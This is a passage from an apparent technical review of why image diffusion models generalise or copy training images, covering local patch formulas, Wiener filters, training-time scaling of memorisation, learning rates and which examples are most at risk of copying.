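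The U-Net trained on faces is the one case where the local formula without equivariance predicts better than the equivariant one. A U-Net takes in the whole image, so it can determine each pixel's position, which helps with faces because eyes and mouths appear in similar places in every photograph. The ResNet uses a patch of at most 17 × 17 pixels for each output pixel, so it can't determine a pixel's position near the centre of the image. Its faces are less well structured, and the equivariant formula predicts them better.

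Changing the architecture tests the explanation more directly than comparing r² values. Kamb and Ganguli retrained the ResNet on digits with circular padding, which joins opposite edges of the image and so removes information about position. The formula without borders predicts textures instead of well-formed digits, and the retrained network produced textures. The formula matched the network less closely here (r² of 0.77), but the unconstrained optimum reached only 0.15.

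The formulas also reproduce the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on images of clothing sometimes generated trousers with three legs or shirts with three arms, and the formulas produced the same faults from the same noise. When the patches are only a few pixels wide, one part of the picture can become a leg without any information about how many legs there already are.

The last row of the table is for a public U-Net with self-attention, which breaks locality because each pixel's estimate can depend on the whole image. Kamb and Ganguli reused the patch widths they had fitted to the ResNet, which may have lowered the score. In most of the 100 pictures, the network's output resembled the predicted mosaic but showed a more coherent object, often with a smoother background. In others, it showed a coherent object with little resemblance to the prediction. A local formula therefore leaves out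 something important about the networks that developers use.

### Locality may come from the data

Each pixel of the ResNet's output can depend only on nearby input pixels, whereas a U-Net can use the whole image. U-Nets reproduce whole training images when the training set is small, which a denoiser limited to small patches could not do reliably. If a U-Net behaves locally on larger training sets, something other than the size of its receptive field must be responsible.

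Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that locality comes from the correlation between pixels in the training images. Their evidence comes from the Wiener filter, the best linear denoiser, which Wang and colleagues also used. Each row of its matrix Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹ contains the weights on all the input pixels for estimating one output pixel. The formula doesn't favour nearby pixels, but for ordinary photographs the large weights cluster around the output pixel, much as they do in trained networks, because nearby pixels carry most of the information about it. On specialised image collections the pattern is very different and follows the main directions of variation in the data.

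Splitting an image into waves shows why the filter is local. In photographs, the strength of a wave typically falls with its frequency f as C/f^α, with α close to 2. The filter keeps a fraction C/(C + σ²f^α) of each wave. It therefore keeps coarse waves and removes fine ones, and because the change between the two is gradual, it combines mainly nearby pixels. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026), a paper on training robots, turns this argument into a proof for Gaussian data with the same statistics at every position. The filter keeps half of a wave when f = (C/σ²)^(1/α). With α = 2, halving the noise level doubles this frequency, so the filter's neighbourhood becomes half as wide. This predicts the shrinking patches that Kamb and Ganguli had to fit.

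Lukoianov and colleagues used the filter to build a denoiser that doesn't assume convolution. For each output pixel, they form a mask from the input pixels whose filter weights exceed a threshold. The mask can have any shape. They then average the training images as before, but measure distance only within the mask. They report that this denoiser matches the scores from a deep diffusion model better than earlier hand-designed formulas do. In their view, the architecture's main role is to capture the locality already present in the data.

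Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues had developed a similar model in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024). It computes a weighted average of training patches at each position and then averages the overlapping results. One version takes the shape of the patches from a trained network's gradients, which show how strongly each output pixel responds to each input pixel. They found that these averages approximate trained denoisers well, both on ordinary noisy images and along sampling paths. Diffusion transformers and networks with attention also give outputs similar to one another's, which is difficult to explain by convolution alone because neither kind is translation equivariant.

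### What a high r² shows

Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, compared all these models on the same task. They generated pictures from 1,000 starting noises with a trained network that includes attention, then measured how well each formula predicted them. They also included a second trained network with a different architecture. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

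| Predictor | r² | Mean squared error × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Second trained network | 0.93 | 1.51 |
| Patch model with weights fitted to a network | 0.76 | 3.70 |
| Wiener filter | 0.72 | 5.45 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues' masks | 0.69 | 4.32 |
| Patches shaped by network gradients | 0.67 | 4.18 |
| Kamb and Ganguli, local and equivariant | 0.66 | 6.10 |
| Kamb and Ganguli, local only | 0.58 | 7.17 |
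| Empirical optimum | −0.14 | 17.90 |

A negative r² means the prediction is worse than a flat picture in the average colour. The empirical optimum is therefore useless for predicting this network, while every other formula captures a good part of each picture. However, the Wiener filter, which doesn't use individual training images or patches, has a higher r² than every formula built from patches of training images except the one with fitted weights. It also had the highest r² on animal faces, with 0.68 against 0.38 for the masks.

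An r² of about 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that a network assembles pictures from patches. As with cosine similarity, a prediction scores well even if it gets only the coarse areas of light and dark right. If these areas account for 90% of a picture's variation, r² can reach 0.9 with no correct details. The masks and the gradient-shaped patches have a lower mean squared error than the filter, so the ranking depends on the measure. The patch models' pictures also looked closer to the network's than the filter's oversaturated ones did, but had artefacts in the details and lacked overall coherence.

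Kamb and Ganguli's 0.95 for a purely convolutional network is much stronger evidence. It is well above what a linear filter achieved for the attention network, and about as high as the agreement between two trained networks. The comparison isn't exact, because the networks differ and Kamb and Ganguli's results table doesn't include a linear filter. Their images are also at most 32 pixels wide, so a patch of a few pixels covers a noticeable part of an object, and the images contain few of the fine details on which a mosaic and a real photograph would differ most.

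The fitted patch model still leaves room for improvement. Niedoba and colleagues adjusted its weights until its outputs resembled those of one trained network, and added generated images to its training set. Even then, its score for predicting a second network was only 0.76, compared with 0.93 for the first network. Adding shifted copies of the training images, as equivariance would suggest, helped at low noise but not consistently at higher noise. Adding mirror images helped at every noise level they tested.

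### Local formulas fit best early in training

Hunt and colleagues compared local formulas with U-Nets that have attention and with diffusion transformers at different points in training. On digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 and faces, agreement peaked after 10 to 30 passes through the data, with a median r² of about 0.85 to 0.93, and then slowly declined. The early agreement held even when the formula and the networks used training sets with no images in common.

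A diffusion transformer has no built-in preference for nearby pixels, apart from the small blocks into which it divides the image, so its agreement with a local formula supports Lukoianov and colleagues' view that networks learn locality from the data. The later decline in agreement shows that locality doesn't permanently restrict these networks. Kamb and Ganguli's purely convolutional networks, by contrast, still matched the local formulas after 300 passes, as we would expect if their architecture keeps them local. In networks with attention, locality is a stage of learning that stopping early would preserve.

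### How much a patch reveals about its source

Hunt and colleagues also worked out when a denoiser with restricted information starts to copy. Their theory covers any restriction, including limiting the denoiser to a patch. They treat estimating each pixel as a guessing game in which noise is added to one of the n training images and the denoiser has to identify that image from the patch.

Before anyone looks at the patch, all n images are equally likely, and the uncertainty is ln n. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.) On average, the patch removes an amount I of uncertainty, the mutual information between the noisy patch and an image from the data distribution. If I is less than ln n, some uncertainty remains and the estimate averages over many training images. If I is greater than ln n, the patch identifies a single image, and the estimate takes its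 value from that image. The boundary between generalising and copying is therefore

I = ln n

For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the limit is 10.8 nats. A patch that provides 8 nats leaves 2.8 nats of uncertainty, equivalent to about 17 equally likely images. A patch that provides 12 nats identifies the image it came from, and the training set would need more than 160,000 images to prevent this.

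If the d values in a patch are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, the information is (d/2)·ln(1 + s²/σ²). Setting this equal to ln n gives the critical noise level that Biroli and colleagues found for the unconstrained optimum, σ_c² = s²/(n^(2/d) − 1), except that d now counts only the values the pixel's estimate can use. With 50,000 colour images the formula gives:

| What the estimate can use | Number of values d | Critical noise level |
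|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 patch | 27 | 0.9s |
| 5 × 5 patch | 75 | 1.7s |
| 15 × 15 patch | 675 | 5.5s |
| Whole 32 × 32 image | 3,072 | 11.9s |

With 3 × 3 patches, an estimate therefore draws on a single training image only when the noise has fallen slightly below the variation in the data. Correlations between pixels make all these levels lower for photographs, as they do for the whole-image figure. Even below the critical level, the finished picture need not be a copy, because different pixels can take their values from different training images.

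Hunt and colleagues prove the criterion for large training sets and large patches, under mild conditions on the data. In tests with 5 × 5 patches on simulated data, CIFAR-10 and faces, the remaining uncertainty fell to zero close to where the theory predicted. They couldn't calculate the mutual information exactly for photographs, so they used an upper bound based on the covariance.

The criterion also suggests how wide the patches should be, which Kamb and Ganguli could only measure. At each noise level there is a critical width beyond which a patch identifies the training image it came from. In one example with noise level 1, patches 15 pixels wide restored a training image perfectly but a new image poorly, while patches 5 pixels wide restored both poorly. The best width was 7 pixels, close to the critical width, because narrower patches leave out useful information and wider ones lead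 to copying.

The critical width grows roughly in proportion to σ√(ln n), and the neighbourhood that a Wiener filter needs grows with the noise at almost the same rate. A local denoiser can therefore use nearly all the pixels it needs without identifying a training image. For photographs, if wave strengths fall as 1/f^(2−ε), then in theory ln n must grow in proportion to L^ε, where L is the width of the image and ε is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If 50,000 images were just enough at one width and ε were 0.2, doubling the width would require about 250,000 images, far fewer than the unconstrained optimum would need.

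The theory describes a formula, though, and a trained network can depart from it. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that the theory omits the effects of training and other inductive biases, such as a preference for linear functions.

### Waves that follow the contours of the image

Kadkhodaie and colleagues looked for the bias inside the trained denoiser instead of assuming one. They calculated how the output responds to small changes in the noisy input y and broke this response down into patterns e₁, e₂, … and factors λ₁, λ₂, …. Their networks have no additive constants, so the output is exactly

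D(y) = Σₖ λₖ(y)·⟨y, eₖ(y)⟩·eₖ(y)

where ⟨y, eₖ⟩ measures how much of pattern eₖ the noisy image contains. (The equation assumes a symmetric response, which was approximately true of the networks.) The denoiser keeps a pattern if its factor is close to 1 and removes it if the factor is close to 0. A Wiener filter works the same way, but with the same patterns for every image. In the trained networks, the patterns changed with the image. They were waves that ran along the contours of a face and across its smooth areas, with higher frequencies for patterns that the network suppressed more. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call them geometry-adaptive harmonic bases.

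Such waves might be the best way to denoise photographs, in which case finding them would reveal little about the network. So they also trained networks on artificial images whose best denoiser they knew at least approximately. The first kind had smooth regions separated by smooth contours, for which contour-following waves are close to optimal. For images of smoothness α, the lowest achievable squared error falls as σ^(2α/(α+1)) as the noise level σ decreases, and the networks' errors fell at about this rate.

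The second kind showed a single disk with varying position, size and brightness on a background of varying brightness. Five numbers describe such a picture completely, so at low noise the best denoiser keeps only five patterns of a possible 6,400. The networks learned these five but also kept some waves along the edge of the disk and across the background. The number of extra waves increased as the noise fell, and the networks denoised less well than the best denoiser would. This is good evidence for an inductive bias, because keeping those waves did not help to denoise these pictures.

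In a third experiment, Kadkhodaie and colleagues shuffled the pixels of every face in the same way, and denoising became much worse. This matters for the dispute about locality because shuffling destroys no information. A Wiener filter would do exactly as well as before, since its weights would move along with the pixels. If the architecture only captured whatever correlations the data contained, shuffled faces would be as easy to denoise as ordinary ones. Convolutional networks evidently learn correlations between neighbouring pixels more easily than correlations between distant ones, so the architecture affects how well a network can use the pixels that the data make informative.

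Unlike the local formulas, the harmonic account can't be used to calculate which picture a network will generate from given noise, because Kadkhodaie and colleagues don't define the waves precisely. The account may also apply only to convolutional networks. Floros, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dragotti (2026), in *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models*, report that An and colleagues (2025) found evidence that it may not extend to diffusion transformers, and that they analysed attention patterns instead.

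Floros and colleagues propose a way to measure, without training, how well any architecture suits different kinds of data. They feed noise levels and a blank image to randomly initialised networks and record the directions in which the outputs vary most and least. Their theory for linear networks predicts that data along the directions of least variation are easiest to learn. To see whether some directions are easier to learn than others, they trained separate models on simple data sets that each varied along a single direction. A widely used U-Net did worse on coarse patterns than on fine ones, contrary to the common belief that networks learn coarse patterns more easily. They trace part of the U-Net's directional bias to the way it resizes images between layers. The measure doesn't predict individual pictures.

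### Models that generate tokens

Bechara, Neogi and colleagues (2026), in *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion*, extended the local formulas to diffusion models that work with tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Here noise means replacing tokens at random. Each token keeps its value with probability α, and otherwise a random draw from the K tokens in the vocabulary replaces it. The empirical optimum again averages over the training examples, but it weights each one by exp(−β·h), where h is the number of tokens that differ from the noisy input and

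β = ln(1 + αK/(1 − α))

With two possible tokens and α = 0.5, each additional mismatch divides a training example's weight by 3. At α = 0.9, it divides the weight by 19. As the noise disappears, the average therefore narrows to the closest training example, and the model copies it. If the network's input is limited to a small window and it treats all positions alike, the best prediction weights training patches in the same way, instead of whole examples.

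Bechara and colleagues tested this on images with pixels reduced to two, four or eight values. They trained convolutional networks with a fixed window on 5,000 images and compared the networks' predictions with the formula's. For CIFAR-10 with eight values, the most probable token was the same in 92% of cases with a 3 × 3 window, 89% with 5 × 5 and 82% with 7 × 7. A 7 × 7 window has about 10⁴⁴ possible contents, so most noisy patches are unlike any in the training set, and the network has to interpolate for them. Larger training sets reduced the disagreement.

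These networks are local by construction, so the experiment shows that training brings them close to the best local function, but not that a network with a larger receptive field would become local. The experiment also compares single predictions, whereas Kamb and Ganguli compared finished images.

Masked diffusion, which hides tokens instead of replacing them, fits the theory less well. The visible tokens are all correct, so the optimum depends only on the training patches that match them exactly. If no patch matches, the optimum is undefined, like the language model's table of counts for a context that never occurred. Trained networks still make sensible predictions in that case. Bechara and colleagues suggest that a network with finite outputs can't reproduce such an abrupt rule and gives some weight to near matches too. They modelled this with the earlier formula, fitting β to each network.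 For CIFAR-10 with eight values and a 5 × 5 window, this reduced the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between formula and network from 4.2 to 0.11, even on patches with an exact match. The fitted β was smaller for wider windows, so those networks gave more weight to near matches. The theory doesn't predict the value of β, which Bechara and colleagues attribute to the architecture and the training process together.

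## Testing whether limited training time explains the gap

If locality fades with longer training, as Hunt and colleagues found in networks with attention, it can prevent copying only if training stops early enough. The hypothesis is that a network could reach the empirical optimum with enough training, but it first learns the smooth part of the score, which any training set from the same source would share, and only much later learns the jagged part that depends on particular examples.

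Suppose the training set is a long list of numbers drawn from a bell curve, including 0.4 and 0.5 but nothing between them. At noise level 0.01, the empirical optimum turns an input of 0.44 into 0.4 and an input of 0.46 into 0.5. Its graph is a staircase with one step per training example. The best denoiser for the bell curve returns its input almost unchanged, so its graph is nearly a straight line. The staircase is this line plus a small sawtooth. A network that has learned only the line generates new numbers, but it copies its training data once it has also learned the sawtooth. Neural networks usually learn smooth functions before jagged ones, which is called spectral bias.

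### Two training times

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, tested the hypothesis by following U-Nets through very long training runs. The training sets contained 128 to 32,768 CelebA faces, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels in greyscale. They trained their main network, which had 4 million parameters, by stochastic gradient descent with momentum, at a constant learning rate and without flipped copies of the images. At 40 points in each run, they generated 10,000 pictures, calculated the FID against 10,000 test photographs and counted copies with the ratio test.

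The FID reached its lowest value after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. It then stayed flat, and the network produced no copies until much later. Copying began after about 300 steps per training image. With 1,024 images, for example, none of the samples were copies after 190,000 steps, but 47.2% were after 1.62 million. The two rules give these predictions for the 4-million-parameter network:

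| Training images n | Good samples from step | Copying from step |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100,000 | 38,000 |
| 333 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,024 | 100,000 | 307,000 |
| 32,768 | 100,000 | 9.8 million |

With fewer than about 333 training images, the model starts copying them before it produces good samples, so stopping early can't give good samples without copying. Above that number, the period when samples are good and copying hasn't begun grows in proportion to the number of training images, n.

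"Good" here means as good as this network gets with that training set. After 190,000 steps with 1,024 images, the FID was 35.1, far from excellent. Marion and Wu's CIFAR-10 experiment confirmed the linear scaling, and its samples also improved as n increased.

The prediction for 32,768 images is less certain than the others. Bonnaire and colleagues compared the training and held-out losses at a low noise level, about 0.14. On smaller sets, the two losses separated before copies appeared, and the time this took also grew in proportion to n. But with 32,768 images, the losses were still close after 11 million steps, when copying should already have begun. Either the separation was too small to see, or the network was too small to memorise that many faces.

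Bonnaire and colleagues repeated the experiment on data from a known distribution, a mixture of two Gaussians in eight dimensions. This let them calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the generated and true distributions instead of relying on FID. The divergence fell almost to zero, stayed there, and rose again when copying began. In this simple case, the network learned the data distribution before it started to memorise.

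### Larger networks and text

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found the same linear rule in much larger networks. They trained U-Nets with about 500 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images for 262,144 steps. The training and held-out losses fell together until a time proportional to n, when they separated and copies began to appear. By the end, the copy rate ranged from 1% for the largest set to 100% for the smaller ones. When they stopped the largest run at the point of separation, it produced no copies and had an FID of 5.4.

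The runs that ended at 100% are strong evidence that a lack of capacity wasn't why the network generated new pictures early in training, at least for training sets of that size. The same network, trained on the same images, later copied them, though its capacity hadn't changed.

Favero and colleagues also followed two networks trained on separate sets of 2,048 faces. From the same starting noise, the networks generated nearly identical pictures until copying began. After that, the two networks' pictures grew less alike, and each network's pictures grew closer to its own training set. Kadkhodaie and colleagues had produced this contrast by changing the number of training images, but here it appeared over the course of training.

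The linear rule also held for Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on a small set of captioned images, and for a text model with 165 million parameters trained by masked diffusion on sets of 64 to 1,024 Wikipedia passages. The largest of these text sets had only 262,144 characters, and the model doesn't predict text one token at a time, so the result is weak evidence about when an ordinary language model starts to memorise.

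### Do the networks just need more repetition?

A simpler explanation for the linear rule is that a network may just have to see each image a certain number of times before it can reproduce it. Copying starts after 300 steps per training image. With 512 images per batch, the network has by then used each image about 154,000 times, whatever the size of the training set.

To test this, Bonnaire and colleagues trained on 128 to 512 images with full batches, so that every step used every image once. The number of steps before copying began still grew in proportion to the number of images, whereas it would have been the same for each set if only repetition mattered. Each image in the set of 512 was therefore used about four times as many times before copying began as each image in the set of 128. These are small sets, but in the experiment with two bell curves the same rule held for full batches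 of up to 4,096 examples.

The likely reason is that the loss is an average over the n training images. With full-batch training, each image contributes 1/n of every update. With smaller batches, an image contributes more to each update it appears in but appears in fewer of them, so its average contribution over many steps is still 1/n. A larger training set therefore reduces each image's influence, whatever the batch size.

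By this argument, the batch size shouldn't change the number of steps before copying. Favero and colleagues report that it hardly did, even when they went from small batches to full-batch training. But in Marion and Wu's experiment, going from 16 to 128 images per batch cut the number of steps about eightfold. The difference may be due to their use of Adam, which rescales each update according to the recent size of the gradients. All three studies agree that the number of steps grows linearly with n at a fixed batch size, but it isn't yet clear whether to count steps or passes through the data when the batch size changes.

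### Wider networks learn and copy sooner

Bonnaire and colleagues also varied the width of the U-Net, meaning the number of channels in its layers. Both training times fell in inverse proportion to the width. For 1,024 images, their results imply roughly the following times:

| Base width | Parameters | Good samples from step | Copying from step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 million | 200,000 | 614,000 |
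| 32 | 4 million | 100,000 | 307,000 |
| 64 | 16 million | 50,000 | 154,000 |

Both times shrink together, so the smallest training set with a safe window stays at about 333 images. But a stopping time that is safe for one network may be too late for a larger one. For example, at 190,000 steps the middle network in the table has not started to copy, but the widest one should have. Three widths are too few to establish the rule for much larger models, as Bonnaire and colleagues acknowledge.

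### Learning times as inverse eigenvalues

To explain the two times, Bonnaire and colleagues analysed a random-features model, a two-layer network whose first layer is random and never changes. It turns a noisy image x with d pixels into p numbers, called features, and training adjusts only the weights A that combine them into a score:

s(x) = A·φ(Wx/√d)/√p

Here W is the fixed random matrix and φ is an S-shaped function applied to each entry. The training data come from a Gaussian distribution with the same variance in every direction.

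The score is linear in A and the loss is a squared error, so the loss is a bowl-shaped quadratic function of A. Gradient descent acts separately on each principal direction of the bowl. In a direction with curvature λ, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate, so the learning time is proportional to 1/λ. If η = 0.1, reducing the error to about a third takes 10 steps when λ = 1, but about 10,000 steps when λ = 0.001.

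Apart from a common factor, the curvatures are the eigenvalues of a p × p matrix that records how the features vary together over the noisy training images. Bonnaire and colleagues calculated these eigenvalues for large d, n and p. When p is much larger than n, and n is much larger than d, there are three groups:

| Number of eigenvalues | Approximate size | What the network learns in these directions |
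|---|---|---|
| d | proportional to p/d | The smooth part of the score |
| n | proportional to p/n | The part specific to the training examples |
| p − n − d | a small constant | Nothing that affects the training or test loss |

With the common factor included, the learning time is proportional to p/(dΔλ), where Δ is the variance of the added noise. For the smooth part, λ = p/d, so the time scales as 1/Δ and doesn't depend on n. The part specific to the training examples has λ = p/n, which gives n/(dΔ), so it takes about n/d times as long to learn, and that time grows in proportion to n. In simulations with 100 dimensions, 6,400 features and 400 to 3,200 examples, the training and test losses separated at times that followed the theory's prediction.

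The number of features p cancels out of both timescales, so extra width makes little difference in this model once p is much larger than n. The theory therefore reproduces the effect of training set size but not the effect of width in the U-Nets.

George, Veiga and Macris (2026), in *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*, had analysed the same kind of model at the end of training. They derived learning curves, which give the training and test errors as functions of n/d, p/d and the number of noise draws per example. Bonnaire and colleagues conclude from this work that the model can no longer memorise once n exceeds p, although some overfitting remains. The matrix A has p × d entries and the training set contains n × d numbers, so at n = p the model has one trained parameter for each number in the training set. The eigenvalues describe how long training takes to reach the errors given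 by George and colleagues' curves.

Favero and colleagues extended the argument about learning times to a broad class of kernel methods, which describe very wide networks in an idealised regime. At low noise, the noisy training data form n separate clouds, one around each image. To copy an image, a network has to learn a small correction, which they call a scorelet, that points towards the image from the area around it. Only the noisy versions of that image, 1/n of the training data, help the network learn its scorelet, while all n images help it learn the smooth part of the score.

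They prove that learning the scorelets takes at least a time proportional to n/σ^ν, where σ is the noise level and ν depends on the smoothness of the kernel. For random features, ν = 2, so halving the noise level quadruples this minimum time. For wide networks with the common ReLU activation, ν = 1, so the minimum time doubles. In simulations, networks with one hidden layer followed the predicted scaling even when training could change their features, a case the proof doesn't cover.

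### What a network can learn before it copies

If training stops before a model begins copying, its samples will be new but may still break the data's rules. Favero and colleagues showed this with an artificial grammar for which they could check every generated string. Each string starts as one of 16 hidden symbols. The symbol expands into two symbols by one of four equally likely rules, and each of those expands in the same way, giving eight visible tokens after three levels. Only 262,144 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible strings obey the rules.

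Their earlier theory predicts that a network needs about 16 × 4⁴ = 4,096 examples to learn this grammar. With 256 training strings, a diffusion model generated valid strings only once it had begun to copy them. With 16,384 training strings, more than 85% of the strings it generated were valid after about 4,096 steps, well before it began copying.

They also tried a five-level grammar that requires about 10,000 examples, and gave the model only 1,024. The model learned the rules that govern short stretches of a string, but satisfied the highest-level rules only when it copied training strings. Before it started copying, its strings were correct locally but wrong as a whole, like the three-legged trousers that the local image formulas produce. Throughout this period, two models trained on separate sets of strings gave very similar predictions, but both had missed the same rules. Maillard and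 Goldt warn about this situation.

### Large learning rates and sharp minima

Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a Big Step*, propose that training might not reach the empirical optimum even with unlimited time, because gradient descent can't settle at a minimum that is too sharp for its learning rate η. Near a minimum with curvature λ, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. With λ = 100 and η = 0.03, the factor is −2, so the parameters land on the other side of the minimum, twice as far away. A minimum is stable only if its largest curvature is at most 2/η.

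The empirical score becomes very jagged when the noise level σ is low. Wu and colleagues show that a network that fits it closely must sit at a sharp minimum, whose curvature grows at least as fast as 1/σ² as σ shrinks. If the learning rate is large compared with σ², training can't settle there. The argument also holds when training uses the exact gradient, so it doesn't depend on randomness in the updates.

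Wu and colleagues' proof covers one-dimensional data and two-layer networks. The gap it guarantees between the network and the optimum depends on how large the network's weights may become. With the limit they suggest, which lets the network represent the optimum, the guaranteed gap shrinks in proportion to σ²⁰, where σ is the noise level. At σ = 0.1, this factor is 10⁻²⁰. The theorem therefore proves that the network can't match the optimum exactly, but not that it stays far enough away to avoid copying.

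Their experiments are better evidence that the effect can be large. They trained small networks on ten points from a two-dimensional bell curve, and gave runs with lower learning rates proportionally more passes through the data. The generated points clustered around the training points at a learning rate of 0.05, but at a rate of 2 they looked like draws from a bell curve fitted to the training set. Since the true distribution was also a bell curve, this experiment can't show whether a large learning rate would prevent a network from learning more complicated structure.

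The learning rate doesn't explain the linear rule either. In Wu and colleagues' theorem, the learning rate has to exceed a threshold proportional to σ²/(n²δ), where n is the number of training examples and δ is the smallest gap between them. If the examples are spread at random over an interval, δ is typically proportional to 1/n², so the threshold doesn't depend on n. Wu and colleagues leave the effect of n as an open question.

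In practice, large learning rates seem to delay copying more than they prevent it. Marion and Wu, who also worked on the theorem, raised the learning rate until training was almost unstable. Copying began later than they expected from simple scaling, but the higher rate had little effect once copying had begun. Because the benefit appeared during training, a theory about where training settles doesn't explain it. Bonnaire and colleagues make a related objection, that models switch between memorising and generalising as n changes even when their learning rates are already large.

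### Is time or capacity the limit for practical models?

Marion and Wu argue that early stopping and the linear rule largely explain why large diffusion models don't copy, because with a large enough training set, copying would start only after any reasonable training budget had run out. They add that standard networks have the capacity to memorise, as experiments on thousands of images show.

Bertrand and Massias consider the capacity question open because real data sets are much larger. The 200,000 colour images in the full CelebA data set contain about 2.3 × 10¹⁰ pixel values, almost 700 times as many as in Bonnaire and colleagues' largest training set. Bertrand and Massias also note that they don't see training losses of zero in practice, and ask whether longer training would eliminate the remaining error.

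A training loss above zero is weak evidence of limited capacity, because heavy noise makes the original image impossible to identify, so even the empirical optimum has a loss above zero. The relevant quantity is the distance between the network and that optimum. Counting pixel values also overstates how much a network has to store, since neighbouring pixels are correlated and a recognisable copy needn't be exact. Still, Bertrand and Massias are right that copying 16,384 small images doesn't show that a network could copy 200,000 large ones.

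The two explanations are compatible. Bonnaire and colleagues propose that each network has a threshold training-set size, n*, which grows with its number of parameters. A network trained on fewer than n* examples can memorise them and avoids copying only if training stops early, while one trained on more than n* never copies, however long it trains. The disagreement is therefore about whether practical models are trained on more or fewer than n* examples.

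The linear rule can be used to check whether limited training time could explain Bertrand and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result, which they attributed to capacity. Their networks stopped copying above about 3,000 images, where 50,000 training steps amount to about 17 per image. Favero and colleagues' largest run, with a network about 15 times as large, had just started to copy after 16 steps per image. The two figures are close, as they would be if training time were the limit, but the set-ups differ and the match may be a coincidence. The figures also show that the 300 steps per image in Bonnaire and colleagues' experiment is not a universal constant. On their synthetic data, switching to Adam greatly reduced the number of steps, but the linear rule still held.

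The decisive experiment would keep the network fixed, increase n, and continue each run well past the predicted start of copying. Researchers would count copies and measure the network's distance from the exact optimum on noisy training images. If time is the limit, copying should begin at the predicted time for every n, and the distance should keep falling. If capacity is the limit, copying should never begin beyond some n, and the distance should level off. The runs would have to be long because the theory of two training times also predicts a plateau between them, which researchers could mistake for a capacity limit if they stopped too early.

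Bonnaire and colleagues' run with 32,768 faces comes closest to this. Its losses had not clearly separated after 11 million steps, in a network with 4 million parameters and a training set of 34 million pixel values. Repeating the run with their 16-million-parameter network would help show why. Under the width rule, the larger network should begin to copy after about 4.9 million steps. If it did, and the smaller network still hadn't after several times its predicted 9.8 million steps, the smaller network's capacity would be the likely limit. Researchers would have to run the same test on full-size images, with the networks developers use, to settle the question for practical models.

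## Predicting which examples will be copied and at what model size

Stable Diffusion generates new pictures for nearly every prompt, yet Carlini and colleagues recovered about a hundred of its training images almost exactly. A copy rate averages over examples with very different risks, as does the training time or data set size at which a model starts to copy. Predicting copies therefore requires estimating which examples are most at risk and how many a model of a given size can reproduce.

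### Duplicates

Duplication changes the empirical optimum itself, because an example that appears k times counts k times in the optimum's average. Suppose the training set contains −1 once and +1 nine times. At noise level 1, +1 is the more probable source of any input above −1.1, including −1 itself. A sampler that follows the optimum ends at +1 nine times out of ten.

Duplicates probably also make copying start earlier. An image with 100 copies in a set of a million contributes as much to the average update as a single image in a set of 10,000, so a network should start to copy it about as early. This estimate extrapolates from the linear rule and assumes that the network can store the image.

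### Labels and captions

When a model receives a label or caption, the best denoiser averages only over the training images that share it. With 5,000 images and 1,000 labels, that leaves about five images per label.

Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, tested this with random labels, which carry no information about the images, and counted copies with the ratio test. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, about 10% of the samples were copies when all the images had the same label, and over 90% when they used 1,000 random labels. When they gave each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images its own label, more than 65% of the samples were copies, whereas a model without labels produced none. A caption that describes only one photograph works much like a unique label, so a model can copy even an image that appears only once in a large training set.

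Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion on 400 photographs from ten classes produced the same effect. When every image had the caption "a picture", 22% of the samples were copies, compared with 47% when the caption named the class. With 1,000 photographs, the figures were 3% and 11%. Training only a small adapter instead of the whole network produced no copies in either case.

### Isolated examples and rare classes

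Biroli and colleagues' critical noise level describes a typical example, but some training examples have many close neighbours and others have none. Merger and Goldt derive a local version of the criterion. For a point in image space and a distance h that corresponds to the noise level, the local coverage p is the share of the data distribution within h of the point. Of n training examples, an average of n·p fall within that distance, and the probability that none does is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1,000 training examples, this probability is 0.004% if p is 1%, but 90% if p is 0.01%.

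The optimum averages over many examples where n·p is large, but returns a training example unchanged where n·p is far below 1, because that example has no neighbours to average with. In high dimensions, p varies by enormous factors from place to place, and Merger and Goldt prove that the switch between averaging and copying near p = 1/n becomes sharp. Their proof replaces the Gaussian cloud around each example with a solid ball.

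To test the idea, they trained U-Nets on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and on small greyscale faces from CelebA, for a million steps each, and generated 4,000 samples from each model. They measured how isolated each training image was by its average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours. They then assigned every sample to its nearest training image and applied the ratio test. Samples near isolated images were copies more often than samples near images in dense regions. Held-out images showed almost no such trend. With more training images, copying became rarer and depended less on isolation, but it persisted at larger training set sizes in sparse regions than in dense ones. Every image in a given training set was repeated equally often, so repetition can't explain why a model copied some images more than others.

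However, the ratio test may exaggerate the trend. Suppose an imperfect copy lies 0.1 from its original. If the next-nearest training image is 0.5 away, the copy passes easily, but if it is 0.2 away, the same copy fails. The held-out images don't control for this, because they aren't imperfect copies of anything.

Classes differed in the same way. Pictures of aeroplanes and ships often share a blue background, so they lie closer together than pictures of cars and trucks, and the models copied them less. In CelebA, the models copied portraits with hats more than portraits without. Only about 5% of the portraits include a hat, and these are also more varied, so the difference could come from rarity, variety or both. A model without prompts also generates few portraits with hats, so copies of them can make up a small share of its output even if each one it generates has a high risk of being a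 copy.

This measure of isolation is useful only on a training set with duplicates removed. An image with ten exact duplicates has an average distance of zero to its ten nearest neighbours, so it would rank as the least likely to be copied. The ratio test would also miss generated copies of it.

### Comparing dimensions

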